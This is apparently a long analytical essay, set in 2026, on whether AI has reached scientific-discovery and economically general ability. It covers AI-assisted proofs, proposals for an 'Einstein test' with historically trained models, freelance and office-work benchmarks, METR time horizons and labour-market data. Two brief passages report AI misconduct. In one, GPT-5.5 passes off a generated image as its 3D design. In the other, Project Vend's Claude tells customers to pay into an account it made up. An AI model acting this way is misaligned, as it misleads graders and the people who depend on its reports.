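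Altman had asked Deutsch about a model that solved quantum gravity and could explain why it had chosen the problem. Chandrasekaran chose this problem himself, and his critics don't think he and Astra have solved it. A correct version of their work would be a new physical theory and would rank well above the year's proofs, though it would still start from general relativity.

AI has contributed to a less ambitious result in physics. The physicist Nathaniel Craig had a strategy for defining the Standard Model, the theory of known particles and forces other than gravity, on a grid of separate points. Astra did most of the detailed proof work. Craig described the result as "far more an answer in principle than an answer in practice", according to VentureBeat.

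### When the check is an experiment

Even a flawless theory of quantum gravity might be wrong about nature. Farmer (2026), in *AI Cannot "Solve" Quantum Gravity Or All Of Physics*, compares it with general relativity, which immediately explained a known oddity in Mercury's orbit. Physicists still wanted a new prediction from the theory. It predicted how far the Sun would bend passing starlight, but they had to wait for an eclipse in 1919 to measure it. By contrast, the Lean community certified the Riemann proof in a day.

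Some laboratory work is quick enough for a machine to do by itself. The AGI Society's list of older benchmarks includes the Robot Scientist. In 2009 the Robot Scientist team reported that its robot, Adam, had suggested which yeast genes were responsible for certain enzymes and then run experiments to test its suggestions. Adam posed small conjectures, which formally places it at the middle level of Hassabis's ranking. But people had given it the kind of hypothesis to look for, and it was not a great scientist.

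Medical research is much slower. Insilico Medicine used AI to choose a protein to target in a lung disease and to design a drug against it. In 2025 it published a trial in which 71 patients took the drug or a placebo for 12 weeks. Better AI might have found the drug sooner, but the patients would still have needed 12 weeks of treatment, and larger trials take longer. So a lack of famous laboratory discoveries is weaker evidence against AI's scientific ability than a lack of famous theorems would be.

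### Whether solving a posed problem is discovery

The table places the main results of 2026 on Hassabis's ranking.

| Result | Who set the question | Signs of a new idea | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jacobian conjecture | Suggested by Mathew | A new counterexample | Solving |
| 67.2% of zeta zeros | Sumner set a harder problem | A better bound on a known quantity | Solving, with a small change of question |
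| Unique Games Conjecture | Khot | A new construction, according to Moshkovitz | Solving |
| Riemann hypothesis | Riemann; chosen by Alpöge | A substitute for multiplicity | Solving |
| Valiant's conjecture | Valiant | Too early to judge | Solving |
| Navier–Stokes problem | Long-standing; a Millennium Prize problem | The November proof follows an expected strategy | Solving |
| Quantum gravity | Chandrasekaran chose a long-standing problem | A proposed theory, in dispute | Creating, if it is correct |

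None of these is a conjecture that mathematicians have accepted as deep. Computers have produced conjectures before. For example, a program called the Ramanujan Machine searched for and found formulas for constants such as π. But a formula that matches a constant to many decimal places is very different from a question that mathematicians work on for 150 years.

People who think AI has met any reasonable discovery standard point out that sceptics once accepted these problems as a test. In *The Age of Wonders and Terrors* (2026), Aaronson recalls that twenty years ago his most conservative colleagues would have treated AI solving a Millennium Prize problem as a reason to panic. He is tired of people who promise to change their minds at the next milestone and then choose another when it comes. The AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky adds that people had named the Riemann hypothesis in advance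 more often than any other problem, which makes it hard to argue that the companies just picked famous problems that suited AI. A week before the proof, forecasters on the site Metaculus expected a solution around 2035, though Mowshowitz notes that many of them don't keep their predictions up to date.

Aaronson's complaint is a fair criticism of anyone who named a Millennium Prize problem as their test and now wants something else. It doesn't apply to Hassabis, who had set his higher standard by January, ten months before the Riemann proof.

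Solving an important open problem should count as a discovery for AI even when people posed the problem, because we apply the same rule to mathematicians. Andrew Wiles is credited with a discovery for proving Fermat's Last Theorem, although Fermat had stated it more than 350 years earlier. Solving such a problem still isn't what Einstein did, and someone who requires that for AGI can consistently say AI hasn't done it. People who call these results discoveries also have to decide who made them. Alpöge supplied the direction for the Riemann proof, so it is clearer evidence of what an expert and Claude can do together than of what Claude can do alone.

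A further objection is that mathematicians want to understand why something is true. In a post on Mastodon, Tao (2026) uses the Navier–Stokes problem as an example. Engineers and weather forecasters don't need to know whether the equations can break down. Mathematicians value the question mainly for the methods they develop while trying to answer it, and Tao worried that an AI solution could spoil it as a source of further progress. OpenAI announced its solution five days later. In *After Math* (2026), the philosophers De Toffoli and Duede ask whether mathematics is about to be "solved", as many people say of chess. This is a serious worry about the future of mathematics, but it has little bearing on how capable AI is. A person who produced a correct proof that nobody else could follow would still have shown extraordinary talent.

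Easy checking matters more for forecasts. With Lean, a system can find out within hours or days whether a proof works, so it can fail hundreds of times and keep going. Yudkowsky expects the same methods to make AI very good at "anything you can definitely test", including improving AI itself. Oppenheim points out that physics has nothing like Lean. Astra almost never went wrong on calculations with known answers, but the gravity paper it helped to write drew serious objections within days. That is a good reason not to assume that a system able to help prove the Riemann hypothesis could also find general relativity, though a single disputed paper, with a human author who shares responsibility for it, can't establish that AI does badly without a checker. Researchers are starting to test whether AI could find general relativity, using models trained only on historical texts.

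## Attempts to run the Einstein test

Nobody has yet given the Einstein test to a system strong enough for the result to mean much. Hassabis proposed it because he counts original discovery as part of general intelligence, but he left the practical details open. Running it would require training a capable AI only on old text, and there is probably too little of that for today's training methods. A few small teams have built weak models this way. So far, researchers have learned more from this work about how to design the test than about whether AI could pass it.

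### Turning the idea into a procedure

*The Einstein Test* (Benrimoh, Mikus and Rosenfeld, 2025) sets out a procedure in which developers first describe how they will train their system. A committee checks the method for bias, and only afterwards reveals which discovery the system must reproduce. The system trains on everything known before that discovery and receives questions that were open at the time. It can request experiments, and a separate team supplies the results if scientists of the period could have done the work at a reasonable cost. The run ends when the system offers an answer or gives up.

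The committee's hardest job is keeping later knowledge out of the training text. Publishers add introductions and footnotes to old books, and library catalogues contain wrong dates. Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, filtered out much of this material, but facts about the founding of Czechoslovakia in 1918 and the US Civil Rights Act of 1964 still leaked into their model. They traced both leaks to long-running serials that their source had dated by the year the series began. The same mistake could ruin an Einstein test. Willem de Sitter explained general relativity to English-speaking readers in 1916 in the *Monthly Notices of the Royal Astronomical Society*, which began in 1827, so a 1916 volume misdated to 1827 could put the answer in the training text.

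A model's knowledge also thins out before its cutoff, because most writing about a given year appears after that year ends. *Lüshi-1840* (2026) describes a classical Chinese model whose knowledge fades gradually, starting before its 1840 cutoff, because most of the court chronicles in its training text stop in 1820. A model with a 1911 cutoff would have similar trouble with recent physics, since Max von Laue published the first textbook on special relativity only that year, and in German. *Henri Poincare Saint Louis Lecture of 1904* (2026) notes that German publications had also summarised Lorentz's theory before Einstein submitted his 1905 paper. A model trained only on English text could miss much of what Einstein knew.

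Training a model from scratch is the cleanest option, but telling a modern model to act as if the year were 1911 would be far easier. *Time Machine Experiments* (2026) warns that this instruction doesn't reliably remove later knowledge. In *AInstein*, Mishra, Sahu and colleagues instead turn landmark discoveries into puzzles without the usual technical terms. That stops a model from looking up the answer by name, but the model may still recognise a problem it has read about many times.

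A historical model can still pick up modern ideas when developers teach it to answer questions. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026), in *Introducing talkie*, used one Claude model to grade their historical model's answers and another as its conversation partner. After this training, an early version wrote in listicles. Luo and colleagues were stricter and built every answer almost entirely from words in a pre-1913 source passage, though Claude wrote the first thousand questions. In an Einstein test, a grader that knows relativity might give slightly higher marks to answers that sound like Einstein. Over thousands of rounds of training, this could lead the model to a theory it would never have found alone.

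The judges also have to decide what counts as relativity. Benrimoh and colleagues would accept any ideas "formally equivalent" to the original, which is too generous for special relativity. The theory relates the time *t* and position *x* of an event for one observer to its time *t*′ for another, who moves at speed *v*:

*t*′ = (*t* − *vx*/*c*²) / √(1 − *v*²/*c*²)

Here *c* is the speed of light. Lorentz had published essentially the same equation by 1904 while still assuming that the ether existed. Zahavy notes that Poincaré called *t*′ "fictitious time", while Einstein took it to be time itself. So the judges would need to ask what the equation means, for example whether two real clocks would disagree after one had travelled and returned.

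Testers could grade a system's attempt at general relativity partly by its numerical predictions. In 1911 Einstein predicted that the Sun would bend starlight by 0.83 arcseconds, but his finished theory gives about 1.75. It also accounts for a previously unexplained drift of 43 arcseconds per century in Mercury's orbit. A system that derived both numbers without adjusting its theory to fit them would have gone well beyond anything it could have read.

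### What the historical models have done

Michael Hla, an independent AI researcher, has come closest to running the test. His project, Machina Mirabilis, uses GPT-1900, a model trained on text from before 1900. 张 reports that Hla gave the model physical observations that might lead to quantum mechanics or relativity, including the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of metal. The model once suggested that light breaks up into many independent pulses, which resembles the light quanta Einstein proposed in 1905.

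This is weaker evidence than it seems, because Newton had described light as a stream of particles two centuries earlier. Einstein's new claim was that each quantum has an energy *E* = *hν*, proportional to the light's frequency *ν*, and a fair marking scheme would require the model to state that relation. The model also failed most of the time. According to 张, it mainly imitated the physics writing of the period without understanding how the phenomena were connected.

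Other teams have trained larger models but for different purposes, and some of their cutoffs are too late for relativity.

| Model | Cutoff | Parameters | Text collected (tokens) | Relativity theory still to be found | Events recalled from before / after the cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-1900 | 1900 | 3.3 billion | About 22 billion | Special and general | 13.5% / 0.2% |
| GPT-1905 | 1905 | 3.3 billion | About 40 billion | Special and general | Not tested |
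| TypewriterLM | 1913 | 7.2 billion | 54 billion | General | 20.3% / 0.6% |
| Ranke-4B | 1913 to 1946, in several versions | 4 billion | 80 billion | General, for the 1913 version | Not tested |
| talkie | 1930 | 13 billion | 260 billion | Neither | 53.3% / 0.9% |

*GPT-1905* is Hla's version with a slightly later cutoff, so its training data includes Planck's early work on quanta. Luo and colleagues built TypewriterLM but did not report testing it on relativity. Levine and colleagues suggest testing talkie on later inventions such as Alan Turing's 1936 theory of computation. They have already shown it a few example Python programs and asked it to write others. It managed only one-line programs and small edits to the examples, such as changing a plus sign to a minus to turn an encoder into a decoder.

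The last column comes from Luo and colleagues, who asked the models about events between 1700 and 2025. They counted an event as recalled if the model gave correct information that wasn't in the question, even if it got the year wrong. A model with poor recall would score low on later events even if many of them had leaked into its training text. If GPT-1900 recalls leaked events as often as the older ones it is meant to know, about 1.5% of the later events (0.2 divided by 13.5) got into its training text. The same estimate gives 3% for TypewriterLM and 1.7% for talkie. The true shares could be higher, because leaked events probably appear in fewer documents and so are harder to recall.

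Other checks confirm that leaks are hard to prevent. Levine and colleagues filtered their text with software that looks for anachronisms, but talkie still contains information about the United Nations and the division of Germany. In his description of one model, *GPT-1900 D34 Physics CLM (Pre-1900 Only)*, Hla acknowledges that the standard GPT-1900's training data included some later text. He trained a separate version without it. Researchers also measure the probability a model assigns to descriptions of events from each decade. The probability falls around the cutoff, as it should, but an average over hundreds of events can't rule out a single article about relativity in the training text.

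### Why a small model's failure proves little

Companies rarely disclose how much text they train their newest models on, but Meta reported using 15.6 trillion tokens for its largest Llama 3.1 model in 2024, almost 300 times as much as Luo and colleagues collected. More old text exists. Levine and colleagues think they can gather well over a trillion tokens from before 1931, though a 1911 cutoff would leave less. They expect the pre-1931 text to be enough for a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT of 2022, which was never a serious candidate for discovering new physics.

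Much of this text is also full of scanning errors. Levine and colleagues found that, for the same amount of computing, a model trained on raw scans performed only 30% as well as one trained on human transcriptions. Simple automatic cleaning raised this to about 70%. Newer transcription software is more accurate but sometimes inserts modern facts.

The gap in computing is even wider. Training a language model takes roughly 6*ND* operations, where *N* is the number of parameters and *D* is the number of tokens it processes. That comes to about 4 × 10^20 for GPT-1900, 2 × 10^22 for talkie and 4 × 10^25 for the largest Llama 3.1. The Llama model, which is already more than two years old, used nearly 90,000 times as much computing as GPT-1900.

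Models this small do poorly even on school science. On a set of difficult multiple-choice questions, most with four options, Luo and colleagues found that GPT-1900 scored 23.9%, about what guessing would give. Talkie scored 35.6%, and Qwen3-4B, a small modern model, scored 51.6%. The questions' modern wording may explain part of the gap. When the team rewrote a different test in older English, GPT-1900 and TypewriterLM improved and Qwen3-4B got worse, though it still came first. GPT-1900 can also process only 2,048 tokens at once (roughly 1,500 words), too few for most physics papers. It would fail the Einstein test even if a much larger language model could pass.

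*Chronologic* (Underwood, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) found that historical models beat modern models at giving a high probability to answers that fit the period. But the historical models couldn't compete with commercial models at writing answers, and the Einstein test requires a written theory.

Developers might make up for the missing text by training the model on mathematical exercises that a computer generates and checks. These exercises need not contain any modern physics, but the choice of exercises could still give the model a hint. General relativity depends on the geometry of curved spaces, which few physicists knew in 1911. Einstein learned about it from his friend Marcel Grossmann, and training a model on that branch of mathematics in particular would give it the help that Grossmann gave Einstein.

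Benrimoh and colleagues accept that a system could fail the test with old data and still make great discoveries with today's. They argue that failure would still matter, because people become intelligent with far less text than AI systems use. A large model's failure might therefore show that current methods learn too inefficiently.

### How much the prompt gives away

The system needs some prompt, or it will have no reason to think about gravity. Benrimoh and colleagues want historians to reconstruct the questions Einstein was asking before he knew where they led. They wouldn't tell the system that an answer exists. Writing such questions is hard, and one of their own samples asks the system to explain time dilation, the slowing of moving clocks. Nobody measured this directly until 1938, so asking a 1904 physicist to explain it would give away a surprising prediction of special relativity.

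Hla's prompts included Einstein's lift thought experiment, in which a person in a closed lift can't tell gravity from acceleration. This gives a model with a 1900 cutoff the key step towards general relativity, which a model with a 1911 cutoff could fairly be expected to know already. GPT-1900 failed even with this hint, which makes the failure stronger evidence of its limits, but the hint would also have made a success much less impressive.

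Naming a puzzle that physicists already knew about gives away much less. Einstein's rivals also knew that Newton's gravity conflicted with special relativity, but they didn't find general relativity, so knowing about the conflict was much less than half the answer. Asking "Is time the same for everyone?" would give away far more of special relativity.

虎嗅网's *给 AI 一个 1901 年的世界，它能发明相对论吗？* (2026) predicts that a 1901 model would fail even if someone pointed it to the right conflict. It predicts that the model would list dozens of explanations but never question absolute time, because its training text assumes it. But Ernst Mach had attacked absolute time in 1883, and in 1898 Poincaré argued that people have no direct intuition of whether distant events are simultaneous. *On the Special Theory of Relativity and Electromagnetism* (2026) derives special relativity by reasoning that was available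 in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries, though this is much easier for someone who already knows the result.

The commentary's point about choosing between explanations is better, since a system could list the right one among fifty and not recognise it. Users of another of Hla's models, *GPT-1900 Contradiction RL v6*, may need to adjust the randomness of its answers to get good results, according to its instructions. That is normal for an experimental model, but in an Einstein test, a physicist who kept adjusting the settings until a promising answer appeared would be doing part of the discovery. The system should therefore have to choose its own final answer.

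One way to handle hints is to give separate copies of the system increasingly specific prompts. The first could ask only for a problem in physics worth solving, and the last could state Einstein's assumptions outright. The weakest hint that led to success would be more informative than a single pass or fail.

### Whether language models can make the jump

If Zahavy is right, more text and better prompts won't help, because a language model of any size would be unable to get from experience to new axioms. He points out that little was wrong with Newton's theory, so a system trained to reduce its prediction errors would have had almost nothing to correct. The theory assumes that an object's resistance to acceleration exactly matches its response to gravity, and by Einstein's time experiments had confirmed this to about one part in a billion. The one known anomaly was Mercury's orbit, which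 astronomers had attributed to an undiscovered planet called Vulcan.

Zahavy argues that Einstein made the jump through "embodied simulation", by imagining the physical experience of falling. Language models have no such experience, so he proposes connecting AI to realistic simulated worlds. *把爱因斯坦的知识喂给大模型，它能发明相对论吗？* (冷眸, 2026) explains that the AI would need to act in these worlds and see what would have happened if it had acted differently.

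He is right that prediction errors couldn't have led Einstein to general relativity, but a system could also try to reduce the number of assumptions in its theories. In Newton's theory, the match between inertial and gravitational mass is a coincidence. A theory that treats them as the same thing needs one fewer assumption, so a search for simpler theories might favour it even when Newton's predictions are almost perfect.

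The claim about physical experience is weaker. *LLMs Don't Pay for the Jump* (Balani and Panda, 2026) offers Max Planck as a counterexample. In 1900 Planck introduced *E* = *hν* to explain the radiation from hot objects, without needing to imagine any bodily sensation. The paper wrongly describes him as reacting to the infinite energy that classical physics predicted, with no data to guide him. He first found a formula that fitted new measurements and then looked for assumptions that would justify it. The example still shows that a physicist can reach a radical assumption through mathematics.

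They think finished language models fall short because being wrong has no physical consequences for them. But keeping classical physics would have had no physical consequences for Planck either, and training already penalises a model's errors.

Balani and Panda also report a reply by Zheng-Xin, who notes that Richard Feynman later reached Einstein's equations by another, largely deductive route. Feynman started from special relativity and quantum field theory and treated gravity as the effect of a particle. His derivation shows that imagining a fall isn't the only way to general relativity, but not that a 1911 system could have used his route, because quantum field theory didn't exist yet.

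Experiments so far don't support the word "structurally" in Zahavy's claim that language models are structurally incapable of the jump. Balani and Panda cite a benchmark by Sun and Saparov in which models must find the simplest hypothesis that explains some observations. The models did reasonably well in simple invented worlds and much worse in complicated ones. A system that entirely lacked the ability should fail in the simple worlds too, although success there doesn't show that a model could invent general relativity. *The Socratic PAUSE* (2026) goes further, claiming that AI now contributes to every step in Einstein's own diagram of discovery, including the jump. This doesn't refute Zahavy, because contributing to a step alongside people is easier than taking it alone.

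Zahavy may also give AI too much credit for induction. 张 describes an experiment in which Mullainathan and colleagues trained a model on many simulated planetary systems, all obeying Newton's laws. The model learned something about the orbits but produced a different wrong law of gravity for each system. It had plenty of data, so the failure was in finding a general rule, which Zahavy says AI has mastered. A general language model might do better than this specialised orbit model. Shalyt, Regev and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?*, see a similar pattern in AI's best-known contributions to physics, which have moved from finding equations towards predicting accurately without a clear theory.

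### A fair pass and a fair fail

For a pass to be fair, the organisers would have to publish the prompts, the number of attempts and the marking scheme in advance, and keep every output. They would also ask the system about later events that nobody could have predicted, such as who won the 1916 US presidential election, because a correct answer would suggest a leak. The system would have to choose one theory, explain what it means for clocks or falling objects, and calculate results that weren't in its training text. Physicists could mark its work alongside plausible wrong theories without knowing which was which. If the system also reproduced a discovery from another period, luck or an undetected leak would be much less likely, and Benrimoh and colleagues would regard five or ten such discoveries as extraordinary.

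A failure is a fair result only if the system is good enough for that failure to be surprising. Organisers should first check that a copy of the system can work out the consequences of Einstein's assumptions when given them, and that it can solve hard physics problems of its own period. If the system could do both but never reached the assumptions itself over many attempts, even with the stronger hints, that would be good evidence for Zahavy's view. GPT-1900 is far from meeting these conditions.

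## How AI performs at paid work

Testing AI on paid work is much easier than running the Einstein test. Researchers can give an AI a task that someone has already been paid to do and compare the results. AI now does well on many of these tasks, but an employee also has to work out what needs doing and get nearly all of it right. Even an AI that could do both might take years to have a visible effect on employment or productivity.

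### Freelance projects

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tests AI on complete freelance projects, such as designing a ring, animating an advertisement or drawing a floor plan. The researchers recruited 358 experienced freelancers from Upwork and bought samples of their past work. After filtering these and adding some projects from elsewhere, they had 240. Each includes the brief, the files the freelancer worked from and the finished product. The median project took 11.5 hours and cost $200, though some very long ones raise the averages to 28.9 hours and $633.

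Three people compare the AI's work with the freelancer's and decide by majority whether it meets the brief equally well and whether a reasonable client would accept it. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass. In the original study, a judgement took 11 minutes on average, which is long enough to spot an empty file but perhaps not a subtle fault in a week's work. The judges agreed 94.4% of the time, but this is limited evidence of reliability because nearly every project failed, and judges who rejected everything would always have agreed.

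The best agent in October 2025, Manus, produced acceptable work on 2.5% of projects. Across all the agents, judges found poor quality in nearly half of the work and missing parts in more than a third. Some videos lasted eight seconds when the client had asked for eight minutes. Manus would have earned $1,720 of the $143,991 the freelancers charged. That is only 1.2% because it succeeded mainly on cheaper projects.

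Scores have risen quickly since then. The table combines results from Mazeika and colleagues, the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, and Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*.

| AI | Reported | Automation rate | Equivalent out of 240 projects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manus | October 2025 | 2.5% | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 4.2% | 10 |
| Claude Fable 5 | Mid-2026 | 15.8% | 38 |
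| GPT-6 Astra | November 2026 | 20.8% | 50 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | November 2026 | 21.3% | 51 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | 41.3% | 99 |

Astra and Opus 5.5 are one project apart, so the index can't show which is better. Fable 5.2 is clearly ahead of both, even though a sample of 240 has a margin of error of about six points either way.

Part of the rise comes from better testing conditions. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) reports that the first agents had one hour per project and little of the relevant software. Later ones had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional programs and a second AI to criticise their drafts. But better models also explain much of the rise. Claude Opus 4.5 scored only about 4% after an early round of these improvements, and Fable 5 later scored almost twice as much as Opus 4.8 in the same tests.

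Human judges are still needed to grade AI's work. When the Center for AI Safety tried an automated judge, it passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while people passed 6.3%. In one project, GPT-5.5 had used an image generator to fake a realistic picture of a bathroom, but its 3D model was crude and misshapen. A judge has to open the 3D model in design software to catch this, which AI judges often can't do reliably.

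The index leaves out physical work, projects that involve talking to the client or working in a team, and work whose results take time to appear. It covers 23 of Upwork's 64 categories. Mazeika and colleagues accept that an AI could score 100% and still be worse than people at the work they left out. Fable 5.2 doesn't yet complete most of the projects that the index does include.

### GDPval and the blind comparison

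AI performs much better on OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025). It covers 44 occupations that are mostly digital and pay the most in total wages, drawn from the nine sectors that contribute most to US output. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote its 1,320 tasks based on their own work, such as preparing a quote for medical equipment or a report on an insurance claim. A typical task takes an expert about seven hours.

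An expert in the same occupation ranks the AI's work against a professional's without being told which is which. The usual score is the share of comparisons the AI wins or ties. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 scored highest in the original study, at 47.6%, so OpenAI's choice of tasks didn't obviously favour its own models. By February 2026 GPT-5.2 Pro had reached 74% (60% wins and 14% ties), according to Brand and Burnham. GPT-5.4 later scored 83%, according to AI Newspaper Today's *OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Scores 83% on Economic Value Test*.

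GPT-5.2 Pro scored 74% on GDPval in the same month that the top score on the Remote Labor Index was about 4%. Much of this difference comes from the tasks. GDPval tasks are mostly research and writing, which language models do well, while the Remote Labor Index uses longer freelance projects that mostly involve images, video, sound or 3D design. Both tests supply all the necessary information, which probably makes them easier than ordinary work. GPT-5 did worse on GDPval when Patwardhan and colleagues cut the prompts to 42% of their original length, leaving out details such as where to find the data.

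The Remote Labor Index requires an acceptable result, whereas GDPval graders only judge which piece of work is better, so an AI can win against a mediocre report without producing one that a client would accept. GDPval's expert graders agreed with each other only 71% of the time, so some wins depend on who grades them.

GPT-5.2 Pro beat professionals outright on most GDPval comparisons, so one could reasonably say it outperformed people at most of the sampled work. On the Remote Labor Index, however, even Fable 5.2 fails more often than it succeeds. Both tests sample isolated pieces of digital work, whereas OpenAI's charter refers to most economically valuable work, however that is measured.

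### Using computers and running office processes

Other benchmarks test whether an AI can operate the software that office workers use. The figures for Astra come from OpenAI's launch post, and the later scores come from Anthropic.

| Benchmark | What it asks an AI to do | Astra, September 2026 | Best score in Anthropic's November comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld 2.0 | Complete tasks on a desktop computer by reading the screen, clicking and typing | 72.6% | 89.3% for Fable 5.2, on version 2.1 |
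| AutomationBench | Carry out business processes that involve several applications | 41.4% | 53.9% for Gemini 4 Carbon |
| Agents' Last Exam | Finish long professional tasks from a range of industries on a computer | 59.3% | Not included |

The OSWorld figures should be read cautiously because they cover only tasks that work offline and give credit for partly finished ones. An AI that completed 70% of every task would score 70% without finishing any. Partly finished work may be good enough when a person can easily take over, but it has little value to an employer if, for example, a payroll system leaves some staff unpaid.

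AutomationBench scores show how quickly AI can improve in a weak area. GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's previous leading model, scored 18.1%, less than half of Astra's result. The best model in Anthropic's comparison still falls short on nearly half the benchmark, even though it tests routine office processes.

### How long a task an AI can finish reliably

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures ability by the length of task an AI can complete. Length here means how long a skilled person takes. The AI itself is usually several times faster. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how its researchers time professionals on software, machine-learning and cybersecurity tasks, then run an AI six times on each one. They fit a curve to the results, roughly of the form

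*p*(*t*) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*k*)

where *p* is the chance of success on a task that takes a person time *t*, and *k* controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h* the chance is 50%, so *h* is called the 50% time horizon.

The horizon is much shorter when the required success rate is higher. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) notes from METR's report that GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes but an 80% horizon of only 25 minutes. In February 2026, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at 14 hours 30 minutes for 50% and 1 hour 3 minutes for 80%, about a fourteenth as long. The next month, METR corrected an error in its method, which reduced the 50% estimate to about 12 hours and slightly raised the 80% estimate.

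Most employers would want a success rate above 80%, but the curve is unreliable above that level. Applied to the February figures, it gives Opus 4.6 a 99% horizon of about nine seconds and GPT-5 about half a minute, which isn't believable because GPT-5 is the weaker model. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon, because measuring one would take many more tasks, most of them very short.

Even the 50% figure is uncertain for strong models. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6. Cotra, who works at METR, doesn't take the 12-hour estimate literally, since few of the tasks are that long and some of the human times are guesses. In May METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview and warned that its tasks couldn't reliably measure anything above 16 hours. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving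 rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) presented an updated set of tests. According to the paper's full title, these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". Today's best models are much stronger than Opus 4.6, so its horizons are more useful for showing how much horizons shorten when higher reliability is required than for judging current AI.

Independent analysts have found other problems with the measure. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) shows that tasks taking a person 30 minutes are barely harder for AI than tasks taking two minutes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) finds that plausible errors in the human completion times could move every horizon by a factor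 of 2.3 in either direction but would hardly change the estimated pace of growth.

The measure also doesn't apply to every kind of work. On the Remote Labor Index, the Center for AI Safety found that AI succeeded about as often on long projects as on short ones. A model might produce digital art in minutes that would take a person hours, yet fail to transcribe a short tune.

### From tasks to a whole job

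Small error rates add up over a job. An AI that gets each step right 95% of the time has a 60% chance of completing ten steps without a mistake, assuming the errors are independent. At 80% per step, the chance is 11%. An AI that notices and corrects its own errors will do better, and many jobs leave time for corrections.

An employer would also want to know which tasks the AI will fail. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, METR found that GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and gave mixed results on the rest. Running GPT-5 again would help only with the mixed group. An average success rate of 50% can still be more useful than it sounds, because a manager who learned which tasks GPT-5 always got right could safely hand those over.

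METR says an eight-hour horizon wouldn't mean that AI could do an eight-hour day's work, because its test tasks have clear instructions and an automatic check at the end, and are closer to what a new contractor could do than to the work of someone who knows the company. In November METR tried tasks that depend more on judgement. It asked models to design new tests for AI, and its staff considered none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

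In a test even closer to employment, Epoch AI, the group behind FrontierMath, gave six models tasks from its own work, as Hong (2026) describes in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* None met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. That standard may be unusually high, but these were leading models, and the tasks were mainly reading and writing on a computer, which they are supposed to be good at.

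Data from inside AI companies suggest a similar gap. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares AI performance on research work at OpenAI and Google with estimates based on METR's time-horizon measure. At 80% success, the estimated horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. This is strong evidence against reading a horizon as a measure of everyday work, but weaker evidence against METR's own measurements, because the estimates were inferred from models' scores on a separate index.

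*Project Vend* (Anthropic, 2025) describes the best-known case of an AI running a real business, a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. For about a month in 2025, Claude Sonnet 3.7 chose the stock, set prices, contacted suppliers and dealt with customers, while people did the physical work. It found suppliers for unusual requests without much trouble, but the shop lost money. When a customer offered $100 for a pack of soft drinks that cost about $15 online, Claude only promised to keep the request in mind. It also sold metal cubes for less than it had paid, let customers talk it into discounts, and for a time told them to send money to an account it had made up.

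Anthropic later gave the shop newer models, better record-keeping and stricter procedures, and the loss-making weeks mostly stopped. Staff could still talk the AI into bad decisions. For example, it was ready to agree a fixed price for onions months in advance until someone pointed out that US law has banned trading in onion futures since 1958. Claude could do most of the shop's individual tasks, but it often neglected the need to make a profit. All these models are now more than a year old, so current ones would probably do better.

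### Jobs, layoffs and productivity

The effects on the wider economy so far are small or hard to attribute to AI. US unemployment was 4.0% in November 2026, though hiring had stalled and employers cut a net 6,000 jobs, according to HRD America's *November jobs report shows surprise loss of 6,000 U.S. jobs* (2026).

Goldman Sachs counts 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026, according to Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026). That is about 5,000 a month, while US employers normally lay off or dismiss well over a million people a month. The count relies on companies' own explanations, and they may blame AI for cuts they would have made anyway or replace people with AI without saying so. Goldman also estimates that construction employment linked to data centres is 319,000 above trend, so the AI boom may so far have added more construction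 jobs than companies have cut and attributed to AI.

Layoff figures don't include people whom companies never hired. The Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US estimate that the United States has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than its pre-pandemic trend would predict, according to Axios' *1m+ missing jobs* (2026). White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. The report attributes the gap to a lack of hiring, possibly caused by AI.

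AI is unlikely to have started the fall, given the timing. In April 2023 the best model was GPT-4, with a 50% horizon of about four minutes, and even in October 2025 no agent passed more than 2.5% of the Remote Labor Index. Higher interest rates and heavy hiring just after the pandemic are more plausible causes of the early losses. AI could explain some of the recent losses, especially if companies stopped hiring because they expected the technology to improve. Goldman sees signs of an effect in marketing, graphic design, customer service and parts of the technology industry, where AI tools are already useful.

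Productivity is a better guide than employment to whether AI is doing useful work, because a company can use AI to produce more without cutting staff. Jason Furman (2026), an economist at Harvard, calls the signs of productivity gains "debatable and not large" in *The AI Boom's Two Engines*. He estimates that building data centres has raised US GDP by about 0.3% so far, or 0.6% including the effects of the stock market boom. This increase isn't evidence of AI's ability, because other expensive construction would also have raised GDP.

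### Why ability and economic effects can differ

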